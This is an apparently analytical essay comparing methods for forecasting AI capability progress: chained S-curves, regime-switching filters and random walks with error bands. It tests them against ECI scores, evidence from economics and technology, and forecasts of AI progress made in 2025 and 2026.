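The model also makes an assumption that is not in the table, and it affects the forecast more than either hazard does. A successor cannot arrive until the current driver has faded, so progress can never exceed 14 points a year. But reasoning models arrived before pretraining had run out. If new drivers can arrive at any time, and each live driver adds 8 points a year to a base of 6, the same two hazards give an expected three-year gain of 49 points instead of 37. Lowering the arrival hazard to 0.25, so that arrivals balance exhaustion, brings the gain to exactly 42, the same as the straight-line forecast.

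The same hazards can therefore produce a forecast above or below the single exponential. The 37 points come mostly from the decision to make successors wait, so they are weak evidence of a coming slowdown.

### A single exponential with an error band

A range of outcomes is only an advantage if the alternative has none, and a single exponential can have one too. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, provide the best-tested method. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

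this year's value = last year's value + average change + random shock.

In an ordinary regression, a bad year is a temporary departure from a fixed line. In a random walk it permanently lowers the starting point for every later year, as a delayed driver does in a chain of S-curves. If the average change comes from m past changes, the variance of the forecast error s steps ahead is

K² · (s + s²/m),

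where K is the standard deviation of the shocks. The first term comes from new shocks piling up. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which multiplies with every step. Because K is also an estimate, the errors follow Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by forecasting from each past year, using only the few years before it, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in one year tended to carry over into the next, and correcting for this made the predicted errors consistent with the observed ones.

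The correction can matter a lot. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond used the correction to estimate a roughly 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price. The uncorrected formula gives about 1%.

They did not model breaks in the trend, though several of their technologies had clear ones. The resulting misses were included in the measured errors with all the others, so their method allows for regime changes without identifying any. But it relies on a sample of technologies whose costs were falling significantly over the whole record, which leaves out some that stalled.

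The ECI provides a simple example of the basic formula. In the six half-years from September 2023 to September 2026, the best score in Epoch AI's data rose by 0.3, 3.5, 12.7, 7.3, 6.2 and 6.3 points. The average is 6.0 and the standard deviation is 4.1. A three-year forecast covers six half-year steps, so the central forecast is a gain of 36 points, with a standard deviation of 4.1 × √(6 + 36/6) = 14. The 80% range is 15 to 57 points.

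This central forecast is almost the same as the two-state model's 37, but partly by coincidence, because this forecast averages over the years before reasoning models. Its range is far wider than the two-state model's range of 26.5 to 42. The two-state model looks more precise mainly because it treats its hazards and slopes as known, leaves out measurement error and rules out progress faster than today's pace. Six changes are a very small sample, but they include one large surprise.

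The 80% range is only as reliable as the history used to calculate it. Using just the last three half-years, when progress was unusually steady, gives a central forecast of 40 and an 80% range of 35 to 45. A forecaster who finds a break in 2024 and applies the formula only to later data excludes the only evidence that breaks occur.

Epoch AI's prediction band has a similar limitation. Its 90% interval for a record-setting reasoning model is 8.0 points wide in June 2026, when the data end, and 10.1 points wide in January 2027. The band surrounds a fitted line, so shocks do not accumulate. It suits a forecast of the next few models if the current regime continues, but it does not account for the possibility that the regime ends.

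Replacing time with another variable may not narrow the range much. Under *Wright's law*, costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from this rule with extrapolations over time and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. If the same holds for AI, forecasts based on research effort and on calendar time will tend to err in the same direction by similar amounts, so their agreement should add little confidence.

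### When the extra structure is worth having

In the simple arrival model, the standard deviation of the gain is the expected gain divided by the square root of the expected number of arrivals. With two expected arrivals, it is 71% of the expected gain, and with twenty it is 22%. Modeling drivers separately therefore matters most when the horizon contains only a few of them and each is large. When there are many small drivers, their sum looks like a random walk with drift, and Farmer and Lafond's formula can produce the forecast with fewer assumptions.

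The two-state model also adds little to very short forecasts. From a live start, it predicts a six-month gain only 0.2 points below the straight line's. Record-setting AI models typically land 1.4 points above or below the trend, so this difference is too small to detect.

The structure is most useful for a decision that depends on the chance of a plateau. Suppose a data centre will pay for itself only if the ECI gains at least 30 points in three years. A straight line with no estimate of uncertainty forecasts a gain of 42 points, which gives an investor no reason to hesitate. The chance of falling short is 17% under the two-state model and 34% under the random walk. Neither figure is reliable enough to decide the question, but an investor who would be ruined by a shortfall should consider both.

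Here the simpler model gives the stronger warning of a shortfall. The two-state model's advantage is that it ties the shortfall to a cause people can watch for. If further reinforcement learning stopped improving reasoning models, the investor could switch the model to the exhausted state at once, and the expected gain over the following three years would drop from 37 points to 28. The random walk would not reflect such news until scores slowed down. Even after a full year with a gain of 6 points, it would still forecast a three-year gain of 32.

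Ge and colleagues left the timing of the next breakthrough to expert judgement. A simulation gives a probability for each possible date. An investor can combine these probabilities with costs, and later events can provide evidence against them.

### Making the forecast possible to refute

The forecaster has to define fading and arrival in advance, using measurements, because people disagree about what counts as a driver. For the two-state model, a suitable rule is that the driver has faded if the best ECI score rises by less than 10 points in twelve months, a threshold halfway between the two slopes. With a typical scatter of 1.4 points in each score, a steady pace of 14 points a year would trigger this rule by chance about 2% of the time. After a fade, a twelve-month gain above 10 points would count as an arrival. The forecaster also has to record which version of the index applies, because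 Epoch AI and METR both revise their scales and a revision can change the slope.

The forecaster should then write down the hazards and slopes, with a range for each, whether successors must wait, and the resulting percentiles for several dates. Some versions are easy to refute. For example, a three-year gain of 50 points would rule out the two-state model as specified here, since its maximum is 42. Hazards are much harder to test, because three years without a fade would have a 47% chance under an exhaustion hazard of 0.25 and a 22% chance under a hazard of 0.5, which favours the lower hazard by only 2.1 to 1.

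A forecast should record adjustments based on judgement separately from the model's output. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates the automation of AI research, lets readers change its parameters and warns that many are intuitive guesses. One of its forecasters moved the median from late 2030 in the model to mid-2032 in the final forecast, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. Both dates are public, so readers can later check whether the adjustment helped.

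Old versions of a forecast also need to stay on the record. AI Futures Project reported that its median date for fully automated coding had moved roughly three to five years later since April 2025, and that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Epoch AI's 2023 model came with a dated list of changes, including a January 2024 note that the earlier charts had counted only the runs in which transformative AI arrived by 2100. Without that note, a reader comparing the probabilities before and after that date could mistake a change in the calculation for a change of opinion.

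## Testing the forecast against a single exponential

A forecaster can test a method without waiting years for the outcome. In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster hides all the data after some past date, fits each model to the rest and compares its predictions with the hidden data. The forecaster then moves the date forward and repeats the test. Extra parameters always improve a model's fit to the data it was given, but they improve its predictions of the hidden data only if they capture a pattern that continues past the cutoff date.

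### A small test on public scores

This example uses the half-yearly gains in the best ECI score since September 2023 (0.3, 3.5, 12.7, 7.3, 6.2 and 6.3 points). Each method in the table forecasts every gain from the third onwards, using the gains before it. The straight line uses the average of all past gains, and a simple alternative averages only the last two. The two-state model uses the Hamilton filter with the same settings as before, including mean gains of 3 and 7 points.

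| Half-year ending | Actual gain | Straight line | Last two gains | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| September 2025 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| March 2026 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| September 2026 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Typical error | | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Most of it comes from the first row, the half-year in which OpenAI released its first reasoning models. All three methods missed that jump by at least nine points. The two-state model came slightly closer, but only because its slow state has a mean of 3 points, which comes from slopes Epoch AI measured later. A fair test would have to estimate both states from the first two gains, which is impossible.

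Hindsight can also enter through the data. Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores jointly, so a 2024 model's current score depends partly on results from 2026. A strict test would use the scores as they stood on each forecast date.

A test should also score the stated probabilities, because a model with randomly arriving drivers can have the same central forecast as a straight line. One check is coverage, which means that about 80% of outcomes should fall inside the 80% ranges. Another is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better.

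In September 2024, the two-state model would have given a 1.8% chance that the next half-year's gain would exceed 10 points. The gain did exceed 10 points, so the model's log score would have been −4.0. A straight line with the same scatter of 2.5 points would have given a 0.06% chance, for a score of −7.4. Farmer and Lafond's random walk estimates its scatter from the data, and with only two past gains it would have given a 10% chance, for a score of −2.3. The random walk scores best here because its range was extremely wide. If the gain had been 10 points or less, that width would have made it score slightly worse than the two-state model, at −0.11 against −0.02.

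### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI ran a much larger test for its April 2026 report, using four measures of progress. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index combining several mathematics benchmarks question by question, with a formula like the ECI's. The fourth was an index based on WeirdML, the machine-learning coding test, corrected for guessing and for the highest attainable score. For example, if guessing gets 25% and the best attainable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25) = 50%.

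Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC |
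| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c · ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b · exp(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

On these measures, the straight line corresponds to a single exponential in time horizon. The exponential in the table grows far faster, because under it the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially.

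The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. After scoring each set of predictions, Epoch AI added one observation and fitted the curves again. It calculated errors for the next model and at 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had chosen six months in advance as the main horizon. It also repeated the test on four versions of the data, including one limited to the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some versions used daily values so that months with many releases would not count more than months with few.

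The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, while a single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. To check how secure each ranking was, Epoch AI repeated the comparison with one observation removed at a time, or a tenth of a daily series, and noted every curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of the repeats. Several accelerating curves also did well on each of the first three measures. The test had few independent trials, since the 22 months between the first ECI cutoff and the report contain fewer than four separate six-month periods.

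The winning curve relied on labels from Epoch AI. Data up to June 2024 contain no reasoning models, so nobody could have estimated a trend line for them then. Later, a forecaster also had to know that the next record-setting model would be a reasoning model. By early 2025 this was a safe guess, but it was based on the news rather than the scores. The result shows the value of recognising a new regime once it has begun, but the test did not measure the ability to foresee one.

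Song and Woźniak describe a class of models like this, in which the analyst decides which regime each observation belongs to. They warn that these models fit much worse than others if the analyst gets the regimes wrong. The models also don't use switching probabilities, so they give no estimate of when the next regime will begin. The piecewise line is closer to what a forecaster could do without labels, because fitting it requires finding the break in the scores.

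None of the eight curves can level off, and only the reasoning split and the piecewise line can slow down. The study is therefore good evidence about whether progress had sped up, but it did not test S-curves. It also scored only the central forecasts, so a model that assigned a reasonable probability to a new driver of progress would not have scored better for it.

### Regime-switching models in economics

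Economists have been testing regime-switching models out of sample since the 1990s, using much longer data records than exist for AI. The models typically fit past data better than a linear model but forecast no better.

Using the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar, Dacco and Satchell showed in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999) that a forecaster who knows the true switching model can still do worse than a random walk. A small error rate in predicting the future regime is enough to cancel the advantage of knowing the model.

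A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one regime holds for a share π of the time, and the mean gains in the two regimes differ by Δ. Always forecasting the overall average adds π(1 − π) · Δ² to the squared error, on top of unavoidable noise. A forecaster who instead names a regime each time, and is wrong with probability e, adds e · Δ². Naming a regime therefore helps only if

e < π(1 − π).

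If each regime holds half the time, the forecaster can misidentify the regime up to 25% of the time and still do at least as well as a single exponential. If one regime holds only 10% of the time, the limit is 9%. Weighting the two regimes by their probabilities is safer, but it loses much of the possible gain because it pulls the forecast towards the overall average.

In *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005) generated artificial series of 200 observations from switching models with settings close to Hamilton's for American output, so the switching model was correct by construction. Even so, its average forecast error was at most 12% smaller than a linear model's, and the advantage had almost vanished by eight periods ahead. Misjudging future regimes caused about 60% of its error, and errors in the estimated parameters caused 10 to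 15%. Uncertainty about the current regime contributed almost nothing.

This is discouraging for AI forecasters, because identifying the current regime is what the Hamilton filter does best. Forecasters also have far fewer than 200 observations, so their parameter estimates would probably have much larger errors.

Tests on real American output have given mixed results. *A comparison of the forecast performance of Markov-switching and threshold autoregressive models* (Clements and Krolzig, 1998) found no consistent ranking between the switching models and a linear one. *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes* (Krolzig, 2000) reports that Clements and Krolzig attributed this to the instability of models with only two regimes. Krolzig then estimated Hamilton's model on data up to 1984 and made 46 forecasts of the following quarter's growth. The linear model did slightly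 better overall.

Krolzig's three-regime version of the switching approach did much better in the recession of 1990 and 1991. A linear model mostly reflects normal times, so its forecasts differ most from a switching model's when the economy is in an unusual regime. Krolzig also found that switching models matter more for forecast ranges than for central forecasts, because the errors do not follow the normal distribution that a linear model assumes.

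In *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, Boot and Pick (2014) made 124 quarterly forecasts of American output. At each date, they used the switching model and the linear model that had forecast best so far. A ratio below 1 in the table means the switching model did better.

| Period | Squared error of switching model ÷ linear model |
|---|---|
| 1983–1993 | 0.849 |
| 1993–2003 | 1.091 |
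| 2003–2014 | 1.023 |
| Whole period | 0.999 |

Over three decades the result was a tie, but testing only the first decade would have favored the switching model, and testing only the second would have led to its rejection. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015) argues that the models' poor reputation is largely due to the choice of test period. Many tests fell mostly within the Great Moderation, the long calm in the American economy that began in the mid-1980s. In a symmetric model with slow, normal and fast states, a linear forecast is optimal while the economy is in the normal state.

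For AI, the choice of period may favour the switching models. A test that starts in early 2024 includes the arrival of reasoning models, and forecasters became interested in such tests partly because progress had sped up. A two-year period without a new driver of progress would probably favour the single exponential.

### Steps and smooth curves in technology

The step-and-wait model of Sood and colleagues is closer to a model of AI drivers. It treats a technology's performance as a staircase, with random step sizes and waits between steps. It estimates both partly from the technology's own history and partly from other technologies, so it can forecast performance even for a technology that has not yet taken a step.

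Sood and colleagues tested it on 25 technologies for lighting, computer memory, displays, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They hid the last five years of each record, fitted the models to the rest and measured the average error in the logarithm of performance. The second column shows results for versions that also used information such as the technology's age and the number of its competitors.

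| Model | Median error, history only | Median error, with extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Step-and-wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Exponential (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Errors of 0.20 and 0.45 correspond to missing by factors of 1.22 and 1.57. The staircase clearly beats the exponential, but so does a forecast of no change. Many of these technologies barely improved during the five test years, which favors any model that predicts long waits.

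Step-and-wait's advantage looks much narrower in the errors for individual technologies. In the versions with extra information, it beat the exponential on 13 technologies and lost on 12, and the average errors were almost equal, at 0.41 and 0.42. On five technologies, including optical discs and copper cable, step-and-wait made no error because it correctly predicted a standstill. Its six largest errors were on LEDs, magneto-optical discs, semiconductor memory, laser printers, thermal printers and fibre optics, and the exponential was closer on all six.

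So the staircase is better for technologies that stall, and the exponential makes smaller errors on those where the staircase fails badly. AI has recently behaved more like a fast-moving technology. METR's time horizon grows almost sevenfold a year, while fibre optics, one of the fastest technologies in the collection, improved by about 55% a year. The average result for old lamps and batteries may therefore be a poor guide to AI, although the staircase's success still matters to a forecaster who expects a plateau.

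*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two laws give similar forecasts because production usually grew exponentially. Differences between technologies affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula did.

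The more complicated formulas did not forecast well. One that combined Wright's law with Moore's law fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Another, with one more parameter than Wright's law, did worse at long horizons, which they attribute to overfitting. None of the six formulas included breaks or successive drivers, so the study is not direct evidence against models that do. But its records were 10 to 39 years long, and if one extra parameter could worsen forecasts there, a model with several S-curves runs a serious risk of overfitting when fitted to a few years of AI scores.

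### A straight line through recent data

A forecaster who suspects a new regime can also keep the straight line and discard the old data. This needs no switching probabilities or list of drivers, but it makes the slope less certain because fewer observations remain.

Suppose there are six half-yearly gains with a scatter of 2.5 points, and the mean gain may have risen by 4 points before the last two. The table gives the expected squared error in the estimated current mean.

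| Method | No break | Break before the last two gains |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all six gains | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Average of the last two gains | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Using only the last two gains adds 2.1 to the forecast error if nothing has changed and reduces it by 5.0 if there was a break, so it is the better choice when the chance of a break is above 2.1/(2.1 + 5.0), or about 29%. Reasoning models were a visible technical reason to expect a break, so a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance above 29% before the scores alone justified it.

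Boot and Pick show that giving the old data some weight makes forecasts slightly more accurate than discarding it, even when the forecaster knows the date of the break. Old observations bias the estimate but reduce its random error. In this example, their formula gives the last two gains 85% of the weight and the four older ones 15%, which lowers the expected squared error from 3.1 to 2.7. When the regimes were uncertain, a related weighting scheme reduced the squared error of their switching forecasts for American output by about 4%.

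Another decision is whether to start the forecast at the latest observation or at the fitted line. Sood and colleagues found that starting at the latest observation generally gave better forecasts. Nagy and colleagues started at the fitted line because this made their errors more stable. Starting at the fitted line makes the forecast too low from the start if capability has really jumped, while starting at the latest observation makes it too high if the latest model's index score overstates its capability.

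### Forecasts of AI since 2025

Real forecasts are a stricter test than a replay of old data, because the forecasters could not know the outcome. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Many came from a panel that included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions). The table adds Cotra's January forecast of METR's 50% time horizon, described in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. All the forecasts are for the end of 2026.

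| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: 50% time horizon | 24 hours | about a working week by November |
| Most of the panel: 80% time horizon | 3 hours | reached in April |
| Todd: 80% time horizon | 6 hours | on track in October |
| Todd: score on FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

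Almost all the misses are in the same direction, but they are not independent, since a single cause, faster progress than expected, could have produced most of them. They are therefore strong evidence that forecasters underestimated this period, but much weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI. However, Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may also prove too high.

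Cotra's forecast illustrates the choice between old and recent data, because its median stayed close to the trend since 2019. Its 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. If a working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the outcome is at or above the 80th percentile, though METR has changed its tasks since January.

An exponential fitted to recent data would have done better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in late November 2025. If the horizon doubled every 165 days, METR's older estimate of the pace since 2023, it would reach 27 hours by the end of 2026. The 131-day doubling time from the task suite that METR introduced in January gives 42 hours. This extrapolation requires dropping the data from before 2023, but it needs no theory of what drives progress.

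After Opus 4.6 came out in February, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That guess looks too high, so one strong model seems to have moved the forecast too far. The same can happen in the filter when an index overrates a model.

Todd attributes the early misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. A two-state regime-switching model that gave each trend a 50% chance would have produced the same central forecast, which minimizes expected squared error. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a forecast of 10 misses by 4 either way, while choosing one slope carries a 50% chance of missing by 8.

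However, the model would have improved the range. If each slope has a 50% chance, a forecaster should expect outcomes near 6 or near 14 and relatively few near 10. A narrow range around 10 would miss both. Two of the five formal forecasts that Todd scored fell outside their ranges. If these were 80% ranges, two or more misses would happen 26% of the time by chance, so the misses are only weak evidence that the ranges were too narrow.

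The filter might also have resolved Todd's doubt sooner. With the settings in the small test above, it would have put the chance of the fast state at 96% after the gain in the half-year to March 2025. It would have forecast a gain of 18.6 points over the next 18 months, slightly below the actual 19.8. The average of all past gains would have given 16.5 points, and the average of the last two would have given 24.3. But nobody could have reliably measured the slopes supplied to the filter at the time, which again limits the comparison.

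The forecast missed on FrontierMath for a different reason. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A switching model fitted to raw percentages would have had the same problem. Forecasters also misjudged what the scores meant for research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. A model of the ECI's slope could have corrected that estimate only if the index had been reliably linked to research mathematics.

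### The missed acceleration of 2026

The most elaborate forecast to fail recently came from the AI Futures Model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compared it with METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration there, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%.

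That is a poor result, with a log score below −3.2. It would shift the odds by a factor of at least five toward a rival model that had given the same event a 20% chance. But the outcome is an estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall factor of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that (measured on a log scale), its contribution would be only 1.23, in which case the forecast might not have failed.

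Ordinary regime-switching would probably not have prevented this miss. METR dated the acceleration to October 2025, so it was already under way when the August forecast came out, but outsiders lacked the data to recognise it. Anthropic's public scores were compatible with a speed-up of either 1.3 or 1.7, depending on which model came last, and a filter applied to those scores would have left about as much uncertainty as the forecasters had.

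The AI Futures Model ties acceleration to the gradual automation of research, so a large change within a few months requires unusual parameter values. A model with a separate chance of a sudden switch could produce such a change more easily, so it might have given the event a probability above 4%. But the forecaster would have had to choose the chance and size of the switch in advance, with almost no past cases as a guide.

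Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new evidence. In those futures, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers is February 2027. But fewer than 4% of the original futures passed this filter, even in the most aggressive version, so the new date depends on rare cases in the model. The date moves later if the futures must also match a slower pace in May 2026.

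They also extended several recent trends without modelling further automation. These simpler forecasts put the same milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Like Cotra's correction in February, the forecasts rely mainly on recent data. They will be too late if progress speeds up again and too early if the recent pace was temporary.
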